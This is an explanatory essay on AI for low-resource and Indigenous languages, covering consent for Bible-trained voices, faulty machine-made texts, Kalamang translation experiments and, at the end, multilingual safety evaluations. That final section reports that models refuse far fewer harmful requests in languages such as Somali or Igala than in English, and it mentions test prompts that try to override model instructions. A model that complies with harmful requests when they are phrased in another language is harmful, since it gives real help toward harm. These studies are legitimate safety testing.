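It is hard to tell how good most of the voices are. Pratap and colleagues paid people to rate how natural the speech sounded, but only the raters for English had to know the language. To check the content, the team ran a recogniser on the synthetic speech and compared the transcript with the original text. By this test, 85% of the voices had a character error rate of 5% or less, meaning at most five wrong, missing or added characters per hundred. But the recogniser was trained on the same recordings as the voices, which lowers the error rate, as Pratap and colleagues acknowledge. A fault like the one Te Hiku's specialists heard in *haka mua* could easily go undetected.

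The voices might also do worse on text other than scripture. Pratap and colleagues tested this in 61 languages and found hardly any difference, with character error rates of 11.1% on Bible text and 11.3% on Wikipedia sentences. In *OpenBibleTTS*, Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) trained voices on Bible recordings in 37 languages and found that the systems they trained from scratch did much worse on other kinds of text. They also tested conversational sentences, which are further from scripture than Wikipedia sentences are, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Listeners rated Google's commercial system highest in most of the languages they evaluated, but in several African languages they preferred voices trained on a single language.

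### Whether Meta had permission

The June 2026 statement written with Pine says that Meta released MMS's synthetic voices in four Indigenous languages of Canada without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. It also says that Meta apparently broke Faith Comes By Hearing's terms.

On the first complaint, Pratap and colleagues' ethics section does not mention asking the readers or their communities. The team reports consulting Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred to use in machine learning. It also checked some word lists with native speakers of a few languages, but says it could not find speakers of most of the languages in the study.

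The complaint is about voices, but the ethicists addressed only the text. In *Modeling the Sacred*, a paper on religious texts in language technology, Hutchinson (2024) asks whether the people who made such recordings gave proper consent, and whether the recordings could identify speakers and reveal their religious beliefs. Hutchinson uses MMS as an example without judging it, and intends the questions to guide future work. They would have been good questions for Meta, which could not have answered them by consulting Christian ethicists.

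The second complaint depends on whether Meta had a separate agreement with Faith Comes By Hearing, and nobody outside has seen one. The non-profit's *API License Agreement* (2021) lets developers build apps that give people free access to the Bible. Users of those apps may have the content only for "personal, non-commercial use", and any other use needs further consent. Training and publishing a thousand synthetic voices clearly goes beyond this. However, the agreement also allows separate arrangements with particular partners, and Meta may have had one. Pratap and colleagues write only that they "obtain" the data from the non-profit and the two websites. Meta does not appear to have answered the critics publicly, so the complaint is plausible but unproven.

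The non-profit's terms require developers to respect the rights of Bible publishers and to use the content in line with the organisation's statement of faith. Even if Meta did have permission, these terms would have done little for the people who read the text aloud, because a company could comply with them without those readers learning that a machine now produces speech in their voices.

Other developers have asked permission before using recordings. MMS also used untranscribed recordings from Global Recordings Network, an evangelical organisation, to identify spoken languages. *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages* (2024) rebuilt that collection, found no clear licence on the organisation's website, and so obtained explicit written permission to use and redistribute the recordings. The rebuilt collection covers 4,023 languages, compared with 3,809 in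 Meta's. Asking was evidently practical, although the permission again came from the publisher.

Hutchinson describes JW300, a collection of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages that researchers copied from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. Masakhane, a grassroots African language-technology group, used it to train translation models until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. Masakhane then asked for permission, but the Jehovah's Witnesses declined. By March 2024, over 180 works had cited the collection.

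MMS is unusual in its scale, but researchers have used scripture this way for decades. Hutchinson searched the main archive of language-technology papers for "bible" and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, depending on the attempt. Of 88 relevant papers Hutchinson examined, 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language. This is some of the best evidence that the practice is common, but it does not show how many of the researchers had permission.

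A team working on Haida, a language of Alaska and British Columbia with fewer than ten fluent speakers, took much more care but still had difficulty settling consent. *Towards low-resource text-to-speech generation for Indigenous Pacific Northwest languages* (Alper, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype voice built from about 30 minutes of recordings by Áljuhl (Erma Lawrence), most of them from 1974. Three of the six researchers belong to a Haida language foundation. They obtained oral permission from Áljuhl's immediate family, but when they published their results they were still seeking permission from the linguist who had compiled the recordings online. They have not released the model, and say that standards for using archived recordings in this way are lacking.

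### The test for religious bias

A speech recogniser trained only on the New Testament might transcribe biblical words that the speaker did not say. To test for this, Pratap and colleagues listed words that were at least twice as frequent in their training text as in Common Crawl's web pages. They then used two sets of recognisers, one trained on the New Testament and the other on readings of Wikipedia, to transcribe the same recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences. On average, the listed words' share of the output was 0.7 percentage points higher for the New Testament models.

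Few of the listed words were religious. The English list included "you", "that" and "they" as well as "jesus". Only two of the Persian words were religious, "Jesus" and "spirit" (or "ghost"), and the New Testament model wrongly produced them in four places. It also produced the word for "hand" 15 times as often as the other model.

This is good evidence that the recognisers do not insert much scripture into other people's speech, at least in the languages tested. But the test covered only 51 of the 1,107 languages, because it needed both web text and suitable recordings. It therefore left out the languages with the least writing of other kinds, where a model has the least other text to offset the New Testament. Because most of the readers were men, Pratap and colleagues also tested whether the recognisers worked worse for women, and found no sign that they did. Of the 27 languages in that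 test, error rates were higher for men in 14 and for women in 13.

Neither test reveals much about values. A recogniser has to transcribe roughly the speech it receives, so a religious training text can have little influence on its output. A chatbot generates its own wording, and one that had learned a language only from the New Testament could easily draw on scripture when someone asked about marriage or debt. It would also lack words for many other topics. Hutchinson cites the observation that Bible translations help a program translate "arise!" but not culture-specific concepts.

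### Omnilingual ASR

Meta took a different approach in a later project, a speech recogniser released in November 2025. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) reports that it covers over 1,600 languages, more than 500 of which had never had a speech recogniser. For part of the training data, Meta had local organisations recruit and pay native speakers, aiming to record ten people for an hour each in every language.

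The speakers could choose from more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances, and could wander off the subject. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended up describing how local species nest. A recording like this contains far more of what local people know and care about than a reading of Matthew's Gospel does, and it includes the hesitations and unfinished sentences of ordinary speech.

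The paid recordings come to 3,350 hours in 348 languages, only 2 or 3% of the transcribed speech used for training. The exact share is uncertain because the amounts Keren and colleagues list add up to more than their stated total. The rest of the speech came from public datasets, licensed collections, projects that Meta funded and Meta's own store of recordings. The team gave low priority to new recordings in languages MMS already covered, so the main source for many of those languages is probably still recordings of a man reading the New Testament.

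| Collection | Transcribed speech | Languages | Basis for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | 44,700 hours | 1,107 | Unclear |
| OpenBibleTTS | 3,469 hours | 37 | Open licence from the publisher |
| Omnilingual ASR (paid recordings only) | 3,350 hours | 348 | Paid work by the speakers |
| Haida prototype | About half an hour | 1 | Oral permission from the speaker's family |

Paying speakers is clearly better than taking recordings from a website, but it does not mean their community has agreed. Meta has published the paid recordings for anyone to use. If a community later objected, it would be in the same position as the critics of Whisper, because other people would already have copies.

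Meta also says communities can add a language themselves by giving the model a few recordings with transcripts. In a test on 32 languages left out of training, ten such examples brought the character error rate to 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best version that used no examples. Since the models are free to download, a community could in principle do this without sending its recordings to Meta.

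The recogniser is much less accurate in languages with little data. Keren and colleagues reported an average character error rate of 3.1% in the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, and 18.0% in the 546 with fewer than 10 hours. Only 195 of those 546 had a rate below 10%. If errors fell at random, a rate of 18% would put at least one in about 63% of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but a reader would still have to correct many words.

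Results look much better for the 881 languages in the middle, with 10 to 50 hours of recordings, as 841 of them had error rates below 10%. A typical New Testament recording falls within that range, and for many languages the test recordings were probably Bible readings too. One version of the model had an error rate of 2.9% on the MMS recordings and 20.3% on the paid recordings of spontaneous speech. The two sets cover different languages, and Keren and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on how well the model would transcribe conversation in a language for which it was trained mainly on scripture.

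Even the paid recordings had labelling problems. Keren and colleagues had a second supplier's speakers check a few files in each of 206 languages, and found wrong language codes in 20 of them. The team caught these errors because it hired people to check, which nobody does for most web text.

Keren and colleagues argue that leaving out small languages is also a choice, and it leaves their speakers without dictation, subtitles and searchable recordings. This is a serious argument, since even a recogniser with an 18% error rate might help a granddaughter search an archive's untranscribed tapes for the one in which her grandmother talks about fishing. The argument supports building recognisers, but it doesn't justify doing so without asking the people recorded.

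### The disaster notices in Alaska

In September 2022 the remains of Typhoon Merbok flooded villages in western Alaska. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company to translate disaster relief information into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq, two Alaska Native languages. In January 2023 KYUK, a public radio station in the region, reported in *Lost in translation* that the translations were unintelligible. A Yup'ik translator at the station recognised words, but they did not form meaningful sentences.

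KYUK and the Associated Press reported that one passage described the reader's husband as a skinny polar bear. Another document was in Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada. FEMA dismissed the company, which agreed to refund its fee.

The statement written with Pine lists this as a harm of AI and says people believe the notices were AI-translated, but the reporting points to another explanation. Gary Holton, a linguist at the University of Hawaii, traced phrases to a published collection of Yupik texts that a Soviet linguist recorded in Siberia in the 1940s. Someone seems to have copied words from the book and rearranged them to look like a translation. This would not have required AI, and the chatbots that might now do something similar were not yet in wide use. The only support for the AI explanation is that nobody has described exactly how the company produced the text.

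The case is therefore poor evidence about AI, but it shows how faulty text in a small language goes unnoticed by everyone who handles it. The agency could not read the text it had paid for. People discovered the mistake because Yup'ik has thousands of speakers, some of whom work at a radio station. The case also shows that linguistic records can do harm when misused, even if nobody trains a model on them. Eighty years after storytellers in Siberia shared accounts of hunting and marriage, flooded households in Alaska received fragments of similar accounts as official advice.

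### Machine-written language books

The evidence that AI was used is stronger for language books sold online. The statement written with Pine describes "vocabulary" books for Indigenous languages that are full of false information and attributed to authors who do not exist. One was for Plains Cree, which is spoken on the Canadian prairies. Amazon took it off sale after APTN News, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, asked about it.

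Alper and colleagues report similar books for Abenaki, Mohawk, Navajo and Ojibwe. They say that much of the text is incomprehensible in any language, and that some of the books name real language experts as authors without their involvement. They write that the books were "presumably" produced by language models trained on scarce material. This explanation fits how these models work, because they generate likely text whether or not the words exist. If a model has learned eighty words of Abenaki and someone asks it for a thousand, it can continue the list with strings that only look like Abenaki. A person could also invent words, but would need much longer to fill a book, and the sales of an Abenaki vocabulary would hardly justify the effort.

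The buyers are often people trying to recover a language their grandparents spoke. They are the readers least able to notice a false word, and they may pass it on to their children. The statement says errors do disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers remain to correct them. This seems right, since a learner of French with a bad phrasebook would soon discover the errors by talking to people in France.

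These reports show that people can produce and sell such books, and that Amazon did not stop at least one of them before journalists called. They cannot show how common the books are. A case becomes known when a speaker notices a book, complains, and finds an interested reporter. Strange and shocking examples are more likely to be reported, which could make the problem look bigger than it is. But a fake textbook in a language with six elderly speakers and no broadcaster might stay on sale for years. To estimate the rate, researchers could choose a hundred languages at random, buy every textbook on sale for each, and pay speakers to check them.

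### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

People who did not speak Greenlandic (Kalaallisut) wrote nearly all of the language's Wikipedia, according to Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Kenneth Wehr, a German student of Greenlandic, discovered this after he took over running the site, which had about 1,500 articles. He also found that a growing number were machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the site and later asked for it to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

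Most of these contributors probably meant well. Someone who sees that the Greenlandic Wikipedia has no article on Canada can paste an English one into a translation program and feel they have helped a small language. Another editor would soon correct the result on a large Wikipedia, but the Greenlandic one had almost nobody to do it.

Judah also reports that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated 40 to 60% of their articles to be uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut edition's pages longer than a few sentences had machine-translated parts. These estimates are rough and cover editions where people already suspected a problem, but they come closer to measuring frequency than any other report here.

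### From faulty output back to training data

Wikipedia is one of the few sources of training text for many small languages, so errors can circulate between its articles and AI models. For example, a translation program might make mistakes in Greenlandic that a volunteer publishes in an article. The next model could learn the mistakes from that article, and somebody might then use the model to write more articles.

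Size makes the difference. Suppose a language has 300,000 words of human writing online, and volunteers add 1,500 machine-translated articles of 200 words each:

1,500 × 200 = 300,000 words, or half of all the text in the language.

In a language with a billion words online, the same articles would be 0.03% of the text.

Speech recognition could start a similar loop. If an archive ran Omnilingual ASR over its untranscribed tapes and a developer later trained a chatbot on the transcripts, the chatbot would learn the recogniser's misspellings as words. The archive could reduce this risk by labelling machine-produced transcripts, but the label would help only if it stayed with the text.

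In the Haida project, Alper and colleagues deliberately trained a model on a small amount of faulty output. Because Áljuhl had died, they tried disguising her voice by putting about 50 recordings through a commercial voice changer, which distorted some of the consonants that English lacks. The word *sg̱íw*, an edible seaweed, came out as *spíw*, which is not a Haida word. The researchers changed the transcripts to match the altered sounds so that the model would at least learn which letter went with which sound. They reported that disguising the voice made the pronunciation less accurate, and they kept the model private. A developer processing a thousand languages automatically would not have noticed the error.

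There is some evidence for each step of the loop in large public models, but no reported case traces a particular error through the whole loop. Nobody has shown, for example, that a wrong word on the Greenlandic Wikipedia caused a later chatbot to use that word. Showing this would require the developer's training data, which is usually secret. Developers can also break the loop by filtering out suspect pages or hiring speakers to check them, and some text is so garbled that an identification program may reject it. The loop probably operates somewhere, given how much machine-translated text these sites held, but its effect on current models is unknown.

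Deleting the bad pages only keeps them out of future crawls. FineWeb2 draws on copies of the web made from 2013 onwards, so articles that Wehr removed years ago may still be in it, labelled as Greenlandic.

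## Experiments on teaching models a language from few records

A model can use a linguist's records to translate a language without any training on them. A grammar, a dictionary and a few thousand translated sentences fit into the context window of many recent models. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that is almost absent from the web. They found that the records help a good deal, but that models gain much more from the dictionary and the translated sentences than from the explanations of grammar.

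### Kalamang and the one-book test

In *A grammar of Kalamang*, Visser (2020) counted about 130 speakers of the language, all over thirty, in two villages on the Karas Islands. The records of Kalamang include a 500-page grammar, a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions, and about 3,300 translated sentences, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024). Thousands of other languages have about as much material or less.

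More than 1,000 of the sentences have glosses, like this one:

| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | na | ma | se | nan=i | koyet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | dog | already | fish (object) | consume | he | already | consume (linked to next verb) | finish |

The translation is "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." Kalamang puts the verb after the object, and the ending *=at* marks the fish as the thing eaten.

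The first experiment was Machine Translation from One Book, a test that Garrett Tanzer built with Visser and others after getting the Kalamang community's permission. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* describes how Tanzer, who did not know Kalamang, set a human score for comparison. Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks with the other records at hand. All the models tested at first scored lower. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the human score, meaning it translated about as well as a diligent beginner. Aycock and colleagues add that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that Tanzer may have learned from them while translating.

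### How chrF++ scores a translation

Researchers can seldom get Kalamang speakers to judge translations, so most of them use an automatic score called chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100. It compares a translation with a reference, usually one that a linguist or speaker has supplied. A program counts the sequences of one to six characters that the two have in common, and also the words and pairs of words. For each length it works out precision (the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation). It then averages each over all eight lengths, giving P and R, and combines them with more weight on recall:

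chrF++ = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

Suppose the reference is "the dog ate the fish" and a model writes "the fish ate the dog". Ignoring spaces, the two share all 16 single characters, 14 of 15 two-character sequences, 12 of 14 three-character sequences, 10 of 13 four-character sequences, 7 of 12 five-character sequences and 4 of 11 six-character sequences. They also share all five words and three of the four word pairs. P and R are both 0.78, so a translation that reverses who ate whom scores 78. "A hound devoured some fish" would score far lower, though its meaning is much closer to the reference.

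Even a wrong translation usually shares some letters with the right one, so a score of around 11 may mean that a model has practically no command of the language.

### Example sentences and explanations

Aycock and colleagues divided the Kalamang grammar into two parts. One contained its example sentences and word pairs, and the other its explanations, which make up about four fifths of the text. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different material and had it translate 100 sentences in each direction:

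| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar example sentences for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The whole book and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Adding the explanations to the examples didn't improve translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues think this is because the explanations mention more Kalamang words. Across prompts, the score correlated closely with the share of the test's vocabulary that the prompt contained. Vocabulary probably accounts for most of the difference, though a correlation across so few prompts can't rule out a small contribution from the grammar itself.

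The team also trained NLLB, a translation model from Meta that is much smaller than Gemini, on the book's 1,239 example sentences. Training took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 into English. A community with this many translated sentences could therefore run its own translator instead of sending its records to Google.

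Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, dispute part of this. They invented pairs of languages, so that no model could have seen them, and gave GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary but no example translations. It made almost no mistakes with tiny grammars and short sentences, which shows that a model can translate from rules. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, roughly what a human language needs. GPT-5 was also worse when verbs in the target language had to agree with their subjects, and worst of all in Hebrew script with vowel marks.

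The two results are compatible, because Petty and colleagues' rules were exact and complete, whereas Visser wrote for linguists and discussed exceptions and doubtful cases in prose. Petty and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason to distrust chrF++, since the scores were well above the share of translations that were exactly right. Some gap is inevitable, because a translation with one wrong ending fails an exact-match test.

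Models can also learn to use such records better. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for each language. The model wrote several translations of every sentence, and the training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers then tested it on Kalamang, which they had left out of the training.

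These experiments used chrF, an older score based only on matching characters, so the results are not comparable with the ones above. On a scale of 100, the score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. In separate runs that each left out one kind of material, it was 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without the sentences and 33.2 without the grammar. Because the training rewarded the same score that the test used, some of the improvement may come from matching letters rather than meaning.

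Training the model on correct translations, a more conventional method, raised its Kalamang score only to 28.6 and made it worse at four other unfamiliar languages. It had apparently learned the languages it was trained on and become less able to use a dictionary for new ones.

One of the test sentences means "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong". Without any records, the specially trained model translated it as "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word", which is fluent English but wrong. With the records, it translated the sentence exactly.

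### Tuatschin and Mandan

A method that works for Kalamang may fail for another language. In July 2026 Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, compared it with Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and Mandan, a critically endangered language of the northern United States. For each language they took 500 test sentences from its grammar and had models translate them into English. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on the grammar's other sentences, and on new sentences that a program made by swapping words in the real ones. Here are the chrF++ scores:

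| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, unaided | 12.03 | 19.58 | 10.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, unaided | 11.27 | 22.28 | 10.47 |
| Gemini with sections of the grammar | 27.76 | 23.48 | 11.24 |
| Gemini trained on the grammar's sentences | 12.68 | 26.39 | 13.09 |
| Gemini trained on generated sentences, average of 32 versions | 14.71 | 25.44 | 10.44 |
| The same, best version | 21.48 | 31.68 | 16.40 |

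The Kalamang figures are not comparable with those of Aycock and colleagues, who used different test sentences. Within this table, the grammar more than doubled Gemini's score on Kalamang but barely changed the other two.

The models could already translate some Tuatschin, probably because they had seen related Romansh text. Training on Tuatschin sentences improved their translations further, though a trained model sometimes interpreted the parts of words too literally and translated the word for "June" as "weeder".

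Mandan's best score was only 16.40, and a developer should expect a lower one, because this was the best of 32 versions. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Mandan's long words, which contain information that English spreads over a sentence. But they also had only 459 dictionary entries for Mandan, compared with 2,558 for Kalamang. If vocabulary matters as much as Aycock and colleagues found, a better dictionary might help despite the difficult grammar.

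No native speakers judged the translations. Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether their systems are competent in the language or only skilled at matching the test sentences. They have not released the systems.

### Kalamang as a test for newer models

GPT-5.2 scored about 12 on Kalamang unaided, although Visser's grammar had been free online for years. It is unknown whether OpenAI trained on the book, but the model evidently learned very little Kalamang from it. A single book has very little effect in pretraining but can make a large difference when included in a prompt.

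Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these may well make better use of a long grammar. Some of the latest work on Kalamang mainly studies how models handle long texts. *DISCO* (2026) describes a system in which one model divides a task among others, each of which sees part of the text. When it had to translate an eight-word Kalamang phrase, an early version gave the whole phrase to a single helper model. After training, the system split the words into three groups, had helpers look up each group, and collected 317 facts instead of 69.

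*SIEVE* (2026) uses Kalamang to test whether a model can absorb a written text into its parameters. The paper prints no examples from the test, to keep them out of future training data. Kalamang is useful to these researchers only while models have not learned it, but a speaker who wanted a Kalamang chatbot would want models to learn the language.

It isn't clear that many speakers want a translator between Kalamang and English. Visser found little enthusiasm for Kalamang materials outside the project, and taught English at the school because many villagers asked about it. Children are growing up without Kalamang, and the adults also speak a local form of Malay. A translator would mainly help outsiders, at least for now.

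### Six hours of Wardaman

Most records of small languages begin as recordings, so a useful system has to transcribe before it can translate. In *WARDEN*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Wardaman, a language of northern Australia with two full speakers. The recordings come from fieldwork that the linguist Francesca Merlan began in 1976. They include 420 audio and video files, but only about six hours of speech had usable transcripts and translations matched to the sound.

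The team first trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to transcribe Wardaman. Whisper requires a language setting and has none for Wardaman, so the team started from Sundanese, an Indonesian language with similar sounds. For each transcribed word, a second program found the closest entries in a Wardaman dictionary and passed them to a small language model, which the team had trained to write the English translation.

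Before training on Wardaman, Whisper made 162 errors for every 100 words spoken. The rate could exceed 100 because Whisper also added words that nobody had said. Training on the six hours cut this to 64, and starting from Sundanese cut it to 52. Zhang and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts sequences of up to four words shared with a reference translation. Their system scored 12.40, compared with 7.54 for GPT-5 given the same transcripts and dictionary entries but no training on Wardaman. Without the dictionary, the trained model's score fell to 6.12.

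These are large improvements, but the results are still poor. One speaker said "I am coming and talking about the moon", and the system wrote "I am here talking language, moon." That might help a linguist find the recording about the moon, but it may save little time as a first draft of a transcript, because the linguist would have to correct about half the words.

### Small models for 350 languages

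Another approach is to train a separate model for each language from scratch. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) did this for 350 languages, using at most a gigabyte of text for each. At the time, large multilingual models were bad at small languages. A program that looked only at the previous token predicted text better than BLOOM, a model with seven billion parameters, in 20 of 46 languages.

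The Goldfish models have at most 125 million parameters, but they predicted text better than all four larger models in the comparison for 98 of 204 languages. In a later test of grammar, they picked the correct sentence from a pair 78.8% of the time, slightly more often than any of the small multilingual models. They were much worse at reasoning, and got 28.2% of multiple-choice questions about a short passage right, compared with 25% for guessing.

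Even this approach needs more text than most languages have. Chang and colleagues required at least five megabytes, and left out languages for which they found only a Bible. Visser's transcribed recordings contain 69,706 words of Kalamang. With an average of 4.5 letters and a space per word:

69,706 × 5.5 = about 383,000 characters, or 0.4 megabytes.

That is less than a tenth of the minimum. An English model the team trained on five megabytes of text began a sentence with "Goldfish are a few years of the most of the most". A useful Kalamang chatbot, like one for a single Māori tribe, would therefore have to build on a large existing model, whose views on most subjects would probably come from text in other languages.

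### Who chose the sentences

The translation scores all measure how closely one sentence matches another. A model could translate every Kalamang sentence about marriage correctly and still give marriage advice that people on the Karas Islands would find absurd. What the records could teach it about their norms, if anything, depends on what the sentences say, and therefore on who chose them.

Visser recorded 25 speakers, but three people worked about nine tenths of the 593 hours that speakers spent on the project. Two were medicine men, Hair Yorkuran and Kamarudin Gusek, who was also a village elder. The third, Fajaria Yarkuran, a housewife with grown-up children, wrote 1,849 example sentences for the dictionary. If most of these are in the collection that researchers now use, she wrote about half of the Kalamang that models learn from.

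Visser chose much of the rest. At Visser's request, speakers retold picture books, explained how to make a basket and discussed a recent funeral. Visser also wrote about 70 questionnaires to fill gaps in the grammar. "They hugged the scared woman" comes from one about adjectives, and "Don't you shout!" is in the book because Kalamang marks a prohibition on both the pronoun and the verb. Neither sentence is evidence of how people on Karas treat a frightened woman or feel about shouting.

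Other examples do reflect some aspects of local life. In one story, a man with a catch of fish asks whether to sell them or split and salt them, a real decision in villages that live largely by fishing. The recordings also cover marriage negotiations, a burial and memorials for the dead. But Visser says the collection still needs more ritual language and songs, and found no public speeches or meetings in Kalamang. If villagers debate in public who may fish where, they presumably do so in Malay, so even a complete record of Kalamang would leave out those debates.

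The grammar's introduction, written in English, contains the plainest statements of norms. Men inherit more land than women, and outsiders must ask a village head before fishing in Karas waters. During a woman's first pregnancy, one of her brothers ties a strip of leaf around her belly and then cuts the strip. The father-to-be ties it to a tree, which then belongs to the brother.

Such passages are of little use in translation experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues' program discards sections on subjects such as a community's history because they do not explain grammar. The program also swaps words, which could misrepresent a custom. If it replaced "brother" with "sister" in a sentence about the tree, the sentence would still be grammatical but would be wrong about who owns the tree.

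The Wardaman recordings are a much richer source. They contain life stories, myths, historical accounts and songs about particular places, which speakers shared with a linguist who worked with them for decades. But a model has to understand the recordings before it can learn from them. In one recording, the speaker said "Nobody went to visit him", which could be a complaint about neglect. A model without training on Wardaman mistranslated it as the command "Don't leave here".

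## Tests of safety behaviour across languages

A model that barely understands a language may also mishandle dangerous requests in it. To test this, researchers give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count how often it refuses. Most find fewer refusals in low-resource languages, sometimes less than half as many as in English. But small models often respond to such requests with gibberish, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone cause harm either. A joint test by government bodies, which used human reviewers, found that models responded only slightly less safely in other languages than in English.

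The usual explanation for the gap is that post-training teaches refusal mainly through English examples. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge, but that models do not reliably apply it in other languages without some training in those languages.

### Refusal rates in English and other languages

In March 2026, Faruna reported in *LSR* on tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna thinks the order reflects how much text each language has in the training data. But each language was tested with only 14 requests, so one request changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points, and Yoruba and Igala differ by about three requests.

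Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all four languages, but the design may exaggerate it. The English requests were blunt, while the others came in a local cultural setting, so the wording changed along with the language. A program then counted refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't" and by treating very short answers as refusals. It would count a longer refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The paper also defines a score for the share of English refusals lost, which for Igala should be:

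1 − 35 ÷ 90 = 0.61

It reports 0.55, which is simply 90% minus 35%. The study is reasonable evidence that a gap exists and poor evidence of its size.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) matched the requests more closely. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations of 100 harmful requests and gave both versions to four small open models, which anyone can download and run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as refusal, compliance or unclear, with the last label covering gibberish, answers in the wrong language and off-topic answers.

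| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Every model refused far fewer requests in Somali than in English, but Aya also complied with fewer, 4 instead of 17. Of the 30 Somali answers that counted as compliance, Dahir found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. Dahir then tried 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Llama and Aya to 2%, and Qwen to none. The models therefore mostly failed to give useful answers in Somali, whether the request was harmful or harmless.

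Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama on 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl's web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of pages, 78.9% in those with 0.1 to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). From the highest group to the lowest, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers.

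Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to a given prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. They conclude that safety training does not carry over reliably between languages.

That measure is very strict. Suppose a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and the judge mislabelled one answer in ten at random. All 12 labels would be right only 28% of the time:

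0.9¹² = 0.28

The labels also overlap. Under the guidelines, an appropriate refusal counts as "safe", but there is also a separate "refusal" label, so the same polite refusal could be labelled "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Odia. The rates of unsafe answers are easier to interpret, and they vary widely by model. Averaged over the 12 languages, 1.0% of answers from Grok-3 and 2.6% from Claude Sonnet 4 were unsafe, compared with 45.5% and 49.5% from two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5.

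### The joint testing exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). They tested in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. For some languages, they used only part of the set.

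A third model judged every answer, then people reviewed the answers, and their verdict replaced the model's wherever the two differed. The main result, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant to the request, averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and each language came within about 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages, with a share of acceptable answers about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

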